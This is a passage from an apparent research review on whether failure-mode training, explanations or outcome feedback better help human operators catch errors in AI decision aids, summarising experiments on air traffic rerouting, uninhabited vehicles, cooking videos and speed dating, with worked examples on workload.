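Most of the explanations discussed so far described the system's reasoning accurately, but an explanation that a designer generates after the fact for a machine-learning model may be inaccurate. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much inaccurate explanations affect people's understanding of a simulated AI. The AI sorted wavy curves into two classes by whether one particular stretch contained a peak or a valley, and a heat map marked that stretch. For some of the 200 participants, the researchers shifted the heat map so that it covered only part of the right stretch. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted how the AI would classify 20 more.

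| Overlap of heat map with the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who could name the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so explanations that were 70% correct were almost useless. The difference between explanations that were 100% and 85% correct was too uncertain to interpret. Even with perfect explanations, some people predicted very well while others stayed close to guessing. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, so an organisation can't find out whether its explanations are accurate enough by asking operators if they find them helpful.

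Baer and colleagues measured how well people understood the AI, not whether they caught its errors. But they cite three experiments in which people made worse decisions with AI support when the explanations were wrong. In one, on architectural styles, people also did worse afterwards without the AI, so wrong explanations may teach people false ideas about the task itself.

An inaccurate explanation can lead operators to accept a wrong recommendation by giving a sensible reason that hides the model's faulty reasoning. It can also lead them to reject good advice by giving a strange reason when the model's reasoning was sound. Operators usually can't tell when this is happening because they see only the explanation.

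### Could explanations expose an error that nobody foresaw?

The main argument for explanations over failure training is that explanations might reveal errors that no trainer knew about. For example, an update might make the rerouting software ignore airspace closures, a fault that no course has covered. If the software then recommends a route that is partly closed, its explanation would list traffic, weather and delay but not the closure. A traffic manager who reads it might notice the omission.

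An explanation exposes an unforeseen error only if four conditions hold. It has to reflect what the software actually did, and the fault has to show up in it. If the software ignored a closure, the closure would at least be missing from the explanation. A frozen weather feed might not show up, because the software would reason correctly from a report of clear skies and give a sound explanation for a route through a storm. The manager also has to read the explanation, even if the route looks reasonable and the software has been right all week. Finally, the manager has to know about the closure from another source and realise that it should have been on the list. If each condition holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the explanation exposes 41% of unforeseen errors. If each holds 60% of the time, it exposes 13%.

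Even the lower figure may be better than the results of a course that covers only known failures, because such a course may not help people catch any others. But the experiments with the best results for explanations are poor tests of this argument, because participants had some idea of what to look for. Gegoff and colleagues told everyone that the aid could overlook a condition or miscalculate its effect, which amounts to a short lesson in failure modes. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, students learned after every mission whether the aid had been right, so they could work out what its mistakes looked like. In the maze experiments, people practised with the AI and learned which of its suggestions were wrong before the test began.

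The hidden instruction in the study by Spillner and colleagues comes closer, since nobody had warned participants that an explanation might contain something odd. Only 13% of those tested noticed it. This figure probably underestimates how much explanations can help, because the instruction appeared with a correct suggestion on the easiest case, where people had little reason to read on. In one respect the figure overestimates how much they can help, because the instruction was stated plainly, while a real fault may appear only as a missing item or a slightly wrong number.

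A fairer experiment would introduce a new kind of error halfway through, without warning, and compare operators who see explanations with operators who don't. It would count only the first such error each person meets, since later ones are no longer unforeseen. It would also include a fault that doesn't show in the explanation, like the frozen weather feed. If operators with explanations catch that fault more often too, they have become more watchful in general, but if they catch it less often, a plausible explanation has falsely reassured them.

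Explanations could still be valuable for catching unforeseen errors even if most operators miss those errors. Suppose 20 traffic managers use the same software and each has only a 10% chance of noticing the ignored closures. If they notice independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them does. Anyone who notices can report the fault, and a trainer can then teach the others to look for it.

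## How does workload change the value of training and of explanations?

Explanations take up an operator's time at every decision, often while other tasks are waiting, whereas failure-mode training is finished before the shift begins. Over months of use, training will often take less time in total as well, since a 30-minute session takes as long as reading an eight-second explanation 225 times.

### What fits into 25 or 12 seconds

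In the earlier example of the traffic manager's 100 flights, the software makes 15 errors on the 30 westbound flights and five on the 70 eastbound ones. All the figures here are invented. Looking at a recommendation and entering a decision takes two seconds. Comparing all the routes by hand takes another 20 seconds and exposes any error. Reading an explanation takes eight seconds and exposes half the errors. Remembering that the software does badly on westbound flights takes almost no time, but it doesn't show which westbound recommendations are wrong.

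With 25 seconds per flight, the manager can fully check every recommendation and catch all 20 errors without help. With 12 seconds, the result depends on whether the manager can use time saved on one flight for another.

| Errors caught, of 20 | 25 seconds for each flight | 12 seconds for each flight | 12 seconds on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Explanations | 20 | 10 | 11 |
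| Failure training | 20 | 0 | 16 |

If every flight has its own 12-second deadline, a manager has time to read an explanation but not to do a full check. A trained manager knows which flights are suspect but can't check them in time. Rejecting all 30 westbound recommendations unchecked would avoid 15 bad routes but also reject 15 good ones.

If the manager instead has 1,200 seconds for the 100 flights, entering the decisions leaves 1,000 seconds. Without help, that is enough to check 50 random flights, which catches ten errors on average. With explanations, the manager can read all 100 and fully check ten flights. A trained manager can spend 600 seconds checking the westbound flights, catch all 15 errors there, and use the remaining 400 seconds to check 20 eastbound flights.

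Under pressure, failure training therefore helps most when operators can move time from safe cases to risky ones, while explanations help most when each case has a tight deadline that still leaves time to read them. A few extra seconds of reading can remove the benefit of an explanation. If the explanation took 11 seconds to read instead of eight, it would no longer fit into the 12-second deadline and would catch none of the ten errors it now catches.

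The advantage of training in this example also depends on what it teaches. In the Berlin spacecraft experiments, an early failure made people check more of the readings behind every diagnosis. That habit takes time at each decision, as reading an explanation does, so a busy operator may have to give it up.

### Sixteen novices rerouting flights

The experiment by Woroch and colleagues is the main evidence on failure training under load. The participants were 16 employees of a Federal Aviation Administration research centre who had never managed air traffic. In each of ten scenarios, they had four minutes to reroute five flights around a storm. Weather counted most towards a route's score. The screen showed the weather, congestion and delay for any route the tool recommended. To see them for another route, participants had to click on it and wait three seconds. Opening the other five routes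 one at a time for every flight would therefore mean waiting for 75 of the 240 seconds.

Participants also had to report overcrowded sectors of airspace and deal with incoming messages. To vary workload, the researchers included four of each in some scenarios and ten in others. They also varied the number of recommendations per flight (none, one or three) and the tool's reliability. A reliable tool's single recommendation was the best route for four of the five flights and the second best for the other. An unreliable tool never recommended the best route, but its single recommendation was always the second or third best of six, so following it was not disastrous.

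Everyone knew that the tool's reliability would change from scenario to scenario. Only the eight people with failure training could predict how reliable it would be. Before each scenario, the screen showed the direction of flight and the name of the algorithm, which they could look up on their printed card.

In the scenarios with recommendations, the trained group scored better when workload was high, t(14) = 2.99, p = 0.010, but training made no detectable difference when workload was low. The effect of training differed significantly between the two workload levels, F(1,14) = 13.29, p = 0.003. Averaged over both levels, the advantage of training was not significant (p = 0.089).

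The t-value implies that the trained group scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher when busy, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 2.6. In points, the gap was more modest, at less than a fifth of the possible range. *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools* (Woroch and Zingale, 2019) reports average scores between 4,000 and 4,300, and possible scores for a scenario from 2,895 to 4,425.

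Woroch and colleagues give much the same explanation as in the example above. Untrained people had time to compare the routes themselves only when interruptions were few, whereas trained people knew when they could skip the comparison. Consistent with this, an unreliable tool lowered scores more when workload was high, F(1,14) = 7.24, p = 0.018. A reliable tool also worked better when it made one recommendation instead of three, presumably because people had fewer options to compare.

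Participants' ratings on ten-point scales suggest that the lesson changed how they used the tool:

| Average rating | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's performance in reliable scenarios | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Tool's performance in unreliable scenarios | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Likelihood of using its suggestions | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Physical demand of the task | 2.8 | 5.6 |

Trained participants also reported relying on the tool more when it was reliable, while untrained participants reported relying on it about equally whether or not it was reliable. In Lee and See's terms, the trained group's trust had better resolution. The gap in physical demand might mean that trained participants clicked on fewer routes, but the researchers did not report click counts. Trained participants may also have been partly repeating the lesson when they rated the tool, since the researchers had told them when it would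 do badly.

Workload itself seems to have increased reliance. At the end, participants rated their likelihood of using a suggestion at 6.6 when busy and 4.8 when not, F(1,14) = 19.33, p < 0.001. The ratings they gave after each flight are less convincing. Woroch and colleagues report a significant increase with workload, but the averages, 5.14 and 5.16, are nearly identical. They analysed scores, response times and ratings, but not how often people took the recommended route, so it is unknown whether the trained group did better by accepting more good routes or rejecting more bad ones.

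### An untrained group that also did better

The follow-up by Woroch and Zingale casts doubt on the benefit of training. They recruited eight more novices and gave them the same task without the lesson about reliability. The new group also learned the task from slides alone, whereas everyone in the earlier experiment had practised on the software between slides. When workload was high, the new group did better than the eight untrained people from 2017, although the researchers had expected it to do worse. The interaction with workload, F(1,14) = 10.7, p = 0.006, was almost as strong as the one for failure training.

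Two groups of eight have therefore outscored the same untrained group in busy scenarios, and only one of them had learned when the tool would fail. Woroch and Zingale suggest that the new participants may have happened to be better at the task. The untrained group from 2017 may equally have been unusually bad at handling several tasks at once, in which case the original experiment exaggerated the value of the lesson. The original groups scored similarly in the scenarios without recommendations, but each person had only one busy scenario of that kind, so the comparison could easily have missed the untrained group's weakness under a heavy workload.

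Woroch and Zingale did not report a direct comparison between the trained group and the new one. It would help, but it could not show whether training works better than explanations under load, because nobody in either experiment saw an explanation. Participants could see a route's weather, congestion and delay, but not how the tool had weighed them.

### Explanations against the clock

Explanations have been tested more directly under time pressure. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to choose an uninhabited vehicle for each mission, with advice from an automated aid. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately, caught fewer of the aid's errors and felt a higher workload. Higher transparency made their use of advice more accurate overall but did not offset the harm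 from time pressure.

This is easy to misread as evidence that explanations stop working when people are rushed. Suppose that, without detailed charts, people's sensitivity (d′) is 1.8 with 25 seconds and 1.4 with 12. There are then three things that charts might do, again with invented figures:

| Effect of the charts | d′ with 25 seconds | d′ with 12 seconds | Benefit of the charts |
|---|---|---|---|
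| They offset the time pressure | 2.1 | 2.0 | Grows from 0.3 to 0.6 |
| They help equally in both cases | 2.1 | 1.7 | Stays at 0.3 |
| They stop helping under pressure | 2.1 | 1.4 | Falls from 0.3 to 0 |

The charts helped overall but didn't offset the effect of time pressure, which fits the middle row best. Tatasciore and Loft suggest that time pressure can affect how people process the extra information. That may be true, but their result doesn't require it, because people did worse when rushed whether or not they had charts.

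The deadline may also have been too long to stop people from using the charts. In Tatasciore and colleagues' 2024 experiment with a similar task, correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average. A 12-second limit would have cut many decisions short but left enough time for others. A six-second limit might have made the charts useless.

The pattern of errors is less favourable to explanations. According to the 2024 paper, the gain in the time-pressure experiment came mainly from accepting right advice, and transparency again made people more willing to agree with the aid. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments with this task, including that one, and found that high transparency led people to accept more of the right recommendations but not to reject more of the wrong ones. If a busy operator mainly needs help catching errors,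 transparency may not provide it, even if its other benefits survive time pressure.

Designers might try to save time by letting operators decide when to open an explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 73 students in one experiment and 88 people in another. Having the choice did not make participants' use of advice more accurate in either experiment than always having detailed charts or never having them. Participants chose the charts on only 41% of missions, although the charts appeared without delay, and 21 of the 88 people in the second experiment never chose them. In the first experiment, participants opened the charts more often on missions they found difficult, which is a sensible way to save effort.

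### When explanations save work and when they add to it

The example with the traffic manager treats reading time as a pure cost. In practice, an explanation can also replace work that the operator would otherwise have to do:

net time cost = time to read the explanation − time saved on other work

The charts in the vehicle task reduced the arithmetic people had to do. Across Tatasciore and colleagues' pooled experiments, high transparency sped up correct decisions and lowered perceived workload. But most correct decisions were acceptances of correct advice, so the benefit may have come mainly from people agreeing faster. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* also describes displays that helped people respond more quickly to system faults or dangerous events.

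*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 US Army pilots on several simulated cockpit tasks at once. Software estimated each pilot's workload and could take over some of the work. In half of the sessions, the display showed what this automation was doing and why. The researchers had predicted that this information would reduce workload, but it increased workload (p = 0.002, η² = 0.35, a large effect). Pilots who were shown it also monitored the systems less well, and they understood the situation less well (p = 0.005).

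Workload also depended on how the type of display combined with the way the automation took over. The worst results came when the display included explanations and the automation took over without the pilot's consent. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing the extra information only on demand or in selected phases of flight.

The pilots in their study had to keep track of who was doing which task, and did not accept or reject recommendations. The results therefore show that a display of reasons can overload experienced people, but not that it makes them follow wrong advice. The display also gave the pilots something extra to watch while other tasks continued, whereas the vehicle charts were about the one decision people had to make.

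In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret the output of an automatic collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. Navigators took longer to understand the system's plans when the display also showed its reasoning, but they did not report a higher workload. Complex traffic generally made the task harder, but it no longer reduced navigators' understanding of the system when the display was more transparent. Explanations can thus be more useful in complex situations, if operators have time to read them. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution where time is short.

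A shorter explanation takes less time to read but omits information. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) studied explanations of what a system was trying to achieve, which they simplified by grouping similar situations. More complex explanations were associated with higher workload, and less accurate ones were generally associated with poorer understanding. They also warn that people given too much information may take in only part of an explanation, or none of it. A manager who reads that route 4 has light traffic but misses that its weather is poor may be worse off than one who reads nothing.

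### People with less attention to spare

Whether an operator can use an explanation also depends on their attention control, the ability to focus on what matters and ignore distractions. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) describes an experiment with the vehicle task in which people saw no, medium or high transparency. Transparency helped people with higher attention control use advice more accurately but did not help those with lower attention control.

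Some operators can gain nothing even when the average benefit is positive. If explanations raised accuracy by eight percentage points for half of the operators and not at all for the rest, the average gain would be four points.

High workload may have the same effect as low attention control, since both leave less attention for the explanation, but this is conjecture. The researchers compared people with different levels of attention control, not the same people under different workloads, and those with better attention control may also have been more motivated or quicker at the arithmetic. If time pressure worked in the same way, the charts should have helped less with 12 seconds than with 25, but there is no clear sign of this in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment. It is also unknown whether failure training depends less on attention control than explanations do. Operators need attention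 to notice that a flight is westbound, although probably less than they need to follow a chart.

### Learning a system's reliability while busy

Failure training might have another advantage when workload is high. If busy operators stop learning from experience how reliable a system is, they have to depend on what they knew before the shift.

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with an automated aid. After every case, the students found out whether the aid had been right, then estimated the chance it would be right next time. In most conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning, for example from 90% to 50% and back. The students' estimates moved towards its true reliability but lagged behind it, and the most recent cases had a large influence.

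One of the models that Strickland and colleagues compared is the delta rule, in which each outcome moves the estimate by a fixed fraction, α, of the surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose α is 0.05 (an invented value), an operator believes the aid is right 90% of the time, and its reliability suddenly drops to 50%. After 20 cases, the operator's estimate falls to about 64% on average. If the operator is so busy that they notice only every other outcome, it falls only to about 74%.

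The experiments did not vary workload, so the idea that busy operators miss outcomes is speculation. The rerouting experiment does not confirm the idea or rule it out, because its failure pattern was hard to guess and participants saw the feedback after each scenario, when they had no other task running.

Workload could do more damage in jobs where operators discover errors only by checking. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time and an operator assumes that every unchecked recommendation was right. Checking half of 100 cases would reveal ten of the 20 errors, so the aid would seem 90% reliable. A busy operator who checked only one case in ten would find two errors, and the aid would seem 98% reliable. The aid therefore looks better to a busier operator, who then sees less reason to check it. This too is conjecture, but it follows the feedback loop between trust and checking that Manzey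 and colleagues described.

Failure training could protect operators from that illusion by telling them the real error rate in advance. It could also make matters worse after an update, because a busy operator would be slow to notice that the training was out of date. The value of explanations may also depend on learning to use them. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, people with charts did no better than people without them in the first third of the session, but were faster and more sensitive in the last third. A new operator on a busy shift might therefore have to spend time reading explanations before getting much benefit from them.

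### Does training hold up better under load?

Training would be better suited than explanations to busy work if its benefit shrank less as workload rose. The benefit of training appeared to grow with workload in the rerouting experiment, while the benefit of transparency stayed about the same under time pressure. This favours training, but the training result comes from a comparison with eight untrained people, who also scored lower than another group that didn't get the lesson. There is also no good evidence that the benefit of explanations shrinks as workload rises.

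The experiments also created workload in different ways. Participants in the rerouting experiment could divide four minutes among five flights, and knowing which cases are risky should help most under that arrangement. Participants in the vehicle experiment had a separate deadline for each mission, so they couldn't use time saved on an easy mission for the next one. The results might therefore differ as much because of the schedules as because of the two kinds of help.

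The rerouting lesson was also unusually easy to use under pressure. It applied to all five flights in a scenario, the signs of trouble were on the screen, and participants could look up the rule on a card. A lesson such as "the software does badly when two storms are about to merge" would make the manager check the weather for every flight, which on a busy shift might take as long as reading an explanation.

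The case for training is therefore strongest when a few obvious signs identify most errors and operators can choose where to spend their time. When each case has a fixed deadline, there is no good reason yet to expect training to hold up better than explanations. An organisation can at least test whether its explanations are usable by timing how long operators take to check recommendations with them, including some wrong recommendations, and comparing that with the time available on the busiest shifts.

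## What happens when training and explanations are tested together?

The experiments on workload tested training or explanations, but not both. Testing the two together takes four groups (neither, each alone, and both), and running quiet and busy versions of the task doubles that to eight. No published experiment seems to have all eight. Several have the first four, but most of these taught people something other than how the system fails.

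### A tutorial and highlights for logic questions

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) is the closest thing to a direct test. Its 249 participants answered multiple-choice questions about short arguments, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on four of every six questions. Half of them also saw highlights on the five pieces of text that had mattered most to the AI's answer. Between two batches of six questions, everyone answered four more, two of which the AI got wrong. Half of the participants got no feedback on these four, while the other half had a tutorial that gave the correct answers and the reason any wrong choice they had made was wrong.

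The tutorial was partly failure-mode training, because people saw the AI make two mistakes. But it was designed mainly to show people their own mistakes, and it did not describe which kinds of questions the AI gets wrong.

In the second batch, neither the tutorial (p = 0.122) nor the highlights (p = 0.148) significantly affected accuracy, and there was no sign of an interaction (p = 0.824). There were also no significant effects or interaction for how often people kept a right answer when the AI gave wrong advice.

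This doesn't show that the tutorial and the highlights work independently of each other. Suppose highlights raised accuracy by eight percentage points among people without the tutorial and not at all among people with it. The tutorial would then fully substitute for the highlights, with an interaction of −8 points. An experiment of this size could miss that, because its margin of error for the interaction is about ten points either way. For resisting wrong advice, the margin is over 20 points, because each person saw only two pieces of wrong advice in the second batch.

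He and colleagues also report that the tutorial's effect depended on how people had judged their own performance. Among those who had the tutorial, people who had underestimated their score in the first batch fell from 73% correct to 55%, while people who had overestimated it rose from 46% to 51%. The researchers suggest that the tutorial made the underestimators overconfident or put them off the AI. But luck could explain much of the change in both groups. People who guess well on six questions will often have scored higher than they think, and they are unlikely to be as lucky on the next six. Both groups' scores moved towards the overall average of 57%, as we would expect even without a tutorial. The researchers did not compare these groups with people who had misjudged their scores but had no tutorial.

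Two studies described earlier each tested half of this design. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, everyone practised with the AI first, and in the small and medium mazes it was wrong on two of the ten practice questions. Explanations still reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, so having seen the AI fail did not make explanations redundant. In the hotel-review experiment by He and colleagues, everyone saw explanations, and practice at finding the AI's mistakes added nothing. Because neither study varied both practice and explanations, neither can show whether one substitutes for the other.

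### The same lesson before the job or with each case

Mozannar and colleagues tested both their training on where a model fails and tips shown while people worked on cases. When a case belonged to one of the groups their program had found, the screen showed the description of that group and advised people to use or ignore the model's answer. These tips describe the model's record on similar cases rather than explain its answer, but like explanations, they come with individual cases and take time to read. The tips contained the same information as the training, so if training and case-by-case help are ever substitutes, they should be substitutes here.

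The table shows how many answers were correct. Everyone also saw the model's usual explanations.

| Task | Training | Without tips | With tips | Effect of tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | No | 77.2% | 81.4% | +4.2 points |
| Traffic lights | Yes | 82.6% | 79.9% | −2.7 points |
| MMLU questions | No | 75.0% | 69.8% | −5.2 points |
| MMLU questions | Yes | 74.4% | 73.7% | −0.7 points |

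With the traffic lights, the interaction is −6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −13 to −1 if we treat the four averages as independent. This is the clearest sign of substitution in any of these experiments. Tips seemed to help only people who hadn't learned the groups in advance.

The evidence is fairly weak. The gain from tips among untrained people was not significant (p = 0.206 after correcting for several comparisons). The tips may also have had little to add for trained people. A simulated team that simply followed ten such rules was right on about 82% of pictures, and trained people already did that well without tips. The "untrained" people had also read the introductory card, which listed the model's accuracy on several kinds of picture. This gave them a little failure training, which probably made the tips look less useful than they would be to a complete newcomer.

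The tips did change how trained people behaved. With tips, they pressed the button to adopt the model's answer on 67% of pictures, compared with 26% without. They also took 7.6 seconds per picture instead of 5.9. Giving trained operators these tips would therefore make them slower and more dependent on the model without making them more accurate.

With the MMLU questions, training had no effect and tips may have done harm (p = 0.101 after correction). Untrained people also took about six seconds longer per question when they had tips. Since neither training nor tips improved accuracy, these results cannot show whether one could replace the other.

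### Meeting the weaknesses first

In the Berlin spacecraft experiments, an early failure made people check more. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) combined early failures with explanations. In the study, 110 students had to find out whether kitchen staff followed a set of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. They had 30 cooking videos and a search tool that used machine learning to find actions and objects in them. The tool recognised some things well and others, such as pineapples, badly.

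Half of the students started with rules that exposed the tool's weaknesses, and the other half with rules it handled well. Within each half, some students also saw explanations, which were the video segments behind each search result, the activities the tool had detected there, and its confidence in those detections.

Students who encountered the system's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes, F(1,106) = 6.55, p < 0.05, a difference of about half a standard deviation. There was no sign of an interaction with explanations. Explanations had no detectable effect on mistakes, so they provided no measurable benefit that encountering the weaknesses first could replace.

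Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first also underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. They encountered the failures during the work itself, so this was not training in the strict sense. Nourani and colleagues' count of mistakes includes those that students made on the first rules, before they had learned anything about the tool.

Students reported using the explanations less if they encountered the tool's weaknesses first (p < 0.05). If seeing a tool fail makes people less likely to read its explanations, training on failures could make explanations less useful regardless of their content. However, the test treated each student's ratings of three kinds of explanation as if they came from three different students, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests.

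Nourani and colleagues also asked students to predict what the tool would find in new pictures. Students with and without explanations were equally bad at this, at 60% correct when guessing gives 50%, but those with explanations were more confident. The difference was clearest among students who had seen the tool's weaknesses first (p < 0.01). Explanations may therefore undo some of the caution that early failures create. That didn't lead to more mistakes in this study, but it could in a job where people check mainly out of caution.

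### Lessons that were not about failures

In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023), 410 people went on a virtual mushroom hunt. They had to pick the edible mushrooms and leave the poisonous ones, with help from an app that classified photographs. Some participants saw explanations, some received a lesson, some received both, and some received neither. The explanations showed the features that had influenced the AI, along with similar examples.

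People who received explanations made better decisions, and their trust better matched the AI's ability. The training lesson had no detectable effect on performance, which surprised the researchers.

Leichtmann and colleagues describe the lesson as additional information on how the AI worked, not as instruction on where it fails. Someone can know that an AI learned from thousands of labelled photographs and still have no idea which poisonous mushrooms it mistakes for edible ones. The result is therefore decent evidence that general education about an AI cannot replace explanations of its answers, but it doesn't show whether a lesson on specific errors, such as "the app often confuses these two species", could.

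Knowing how a system works may be more useful when it includes knowing what the system takes into account. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had students use advice from an automated aid to steer a simulated ship away from collisions. The aid recommended the wrong direction on four of 32 turns. In the first experiment, 72 students read beforehand that the aid considered how far apart the ships would pass, how little the student's ship would have to deviate from its course, and whether the turn followed the rules of navigation. In a separate experiment, half of the participants saw the aid's confidence with each recommendation.

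The researchers conclude that the instructions made people follow the aid more and steer more safely, while the confidence estimates had no benefit. The evidence on the instructions is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the first experiment had no group without them. Pharmer and colleagues instead compared its participants with those in an earlier study, who had followed the aid 71% of the time. But the aid had changed between the two studies. The old version did not account for the rules of navigation, which generally require a ship to turn right and pass behind the other one. People followed 89% of its advice to turn right but only 63% of its advice to turn left. The new version favored right turns, so people may have followed it more because its advice matched what they had been taught more often.

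The instructions were also closer to an explanation given in advance than to failure training. Students knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often or when it failed. Because the two experiments were separate, nobody knows whether confidence estimates would have helped people more if they hadn't received the instructions.

A reminder to check carefully seems to add little to explanations. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports an experiment with uninhabited vehicles in which every participant worked with both low and high transparency. Half of the participants also received "trust calibration feedback", a message that appeared when their trust was miscalibrated and told them to take their time and check the display carefully. Higher transparency made people's use of advice more accurate, sped up their decisions and lowered their perceived workload. The message did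 not improve accuracy at either level of transparency.

Such a message is a general warning given during the job. It tells people to look harder but not what to look for, like the warnings that led people to open more pages about job applicants without choosing better candidates. Its failure doesn't show that a lesson about the aid's actual mistakes would also fail, since that lesson might have taught people which numbers on the display to compare.

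### Explanations with and without the correct answer

Outcome feedback can reveal a system's mistakes more directly than any of these lessons. Most of the evidence on combining it with explanations comes from comparisons between studies. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, covering 74 studies and 370 results. They measured synergy, which is how much better a person and an AI do together than whichever of them does better alone:

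synergy = (performance together − performance of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation

Synergy is a demanding standard. If a person alone is right 70% of the time, an AI alone 80% and the two together 77%, the AI has helped the person, but synergy is negative because the AI does better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found negative synergy on average, and explanations did not change that.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a separate paper from *Beyond AI advice*. They suspected that participants had done badly because most studies gave them no chance to learn. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or outcome feedback. Only ten studies told participants the correct answers in any condition.

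The table gives average synergy as Hedges' g, a measure in standard deviations, with 95% credible intervals.

| Results included | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |

Among results with explanations, feedback was associated with a 0.60 increase in synergy (interval 0 to 0.94). Among results without explanations, it made no clear difference. We would expect this if feedback and explanations were complements. People who find out which answers were wrong can learn what the explanations for wrong answers look like. Without that feedback, they may be persuaded by those explanations.

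The figure of −0.31 compares people who see explanations with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. It doesn't compare them with people who get the same advice unexplained, so it doesn't show that adding explanations makes people worse. Treating the "all" row as a weighted average gives a very rough estimate of the effect of explanations. On that basis, synergy without explanations was about 0 when there was no feedback and about 0.1 when there was. Explanations would then lower synergy by 0.3 without feedback and raise it by about 0.2 with feedback.

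There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. The combination of explanations and feedback accounts for only 24 of the 370 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the comparison is between different studies, with different tasks, participants and AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues found that synergy tends to be positive when people are better than the AI at the task. If the studies with feedback happened to use such tasks, the tasks could explain what looks like a benefit of feedback. Berger and colleagues added each characteristic from the original meta-analysis to their model in turn, and the direction of the effects stayed the same in all 12 versions. This makes it less likely that any one of those characteristics explains the result, but a combination of differences, or one that nobody recorded, still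 could.

Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. They also point out that feedback can help only if it is accurate and timely, and if people have some way to predict the answer. Their estimate may be too low because most studies report only average performance over a whole session, including the early cases, before people could have learned anything.

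### How feedback resembles failure training

Outcome feedback and failure training can both teach operators when a system goes wrong. If the traffic manager learns the best route after every flight, then over 30 flights they will see the rerouting software make four or five errors on about nine westbound flights and only one or two on the 21 eastbound ones. A manager who thinks of sorting the flights by direction could work out what a trainer would have taught, that the software is wrong more often on westbound flights.

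But the manager has to think of it. The participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments estimated an AI's error rate quite well but did not act on the fact that it always failed on the same kind of sample. Feedback is also a slow way to learn about rare failures. If the software makes a certain mistake on one flight in 100, there is a 26% chance of seeing it in 30 flights, whereas a trainer can show it in the first five minutes.

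Feedback has some advantages of its own. Operators see failures as often as they really happen, whereas a course full of staged errors can make the system seem worse than it is. They also learn about their own mistakes and can notice when an update has changed the system. But many jobs don't provide this feedback. After a flight lands, the traffic manager knows how long it was delayed on the route it took, but not how long it would have been delayed on the other five.

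Berger and colleagues expect learning to matter most when people and the AI are good at different kinds of cases. They cite a 2025 paper by Rieger and colleagues, *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, on this point. Information about an AI's weaknesses counts as failure-mode training if people get it before the job, but it is closer to an explanation, like one of Mozannar's tips, if they get it with a recommendation.

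If feedback helps because people learn from it which explanations come with wrong answers, failure training that shows each failure with its explanation could help in the same way. The practice with hotel reviews was close to this and did not help, but it included only eight reviews, and the highlighted words may not look different when the AI is wrong. A fairer trial would use a task like the mazes, where the explanations do look different.

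### A randomised test of feedback

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports the kind of experiment that Berger and colleagues call for. In it, 1,511 participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants first judged 12 couples on their own, then judged the same couples again with an AI's prediction. The prediction came with no explanation, a general explanation of which facts most influenced the AI's predictions, or a specific explanation for each couple. Half of the participants were also told the real outcome after each couple.

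The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI's prediction:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

Someone who first says 40%, sees the AI predict 70% and settles on 55% has a weight of advice of 0.5. A final answer of 80% gives 1.33 because the person overshot the AI's prediction, and a final answer of 30% gives −0.33 because they moved away from it.

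Feedback, unlike explanations, reliably increased the weight people gave to advice. Both had only modest effects on people's accuracy. Ahn and colleagues found that feedback led people to overshoot more and to contradict the AI more. When people had followed the AI and its answer turned out to be further from the truth than their own first answer, they trusted it much less when judging later couples.

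That reaction makes sense in the spacecraft simulation, where a wrong diagnosis is a mistake by the system, but less so in speed dating, where it may be bad luck. If a perfectly calibrated AI gives couples a 70% chance of wanting a second date, three in ten of them will still not want one. People who penalize the AI for those three are reacting to chance, and 12 couples are far too few for chance to even out. Berger and colleagues' caveat about noisy feedback therefore applies, which makes the experiment a hard test for feedback. It still shows that combining feedback with explanations does not reliably lead to good decisions.

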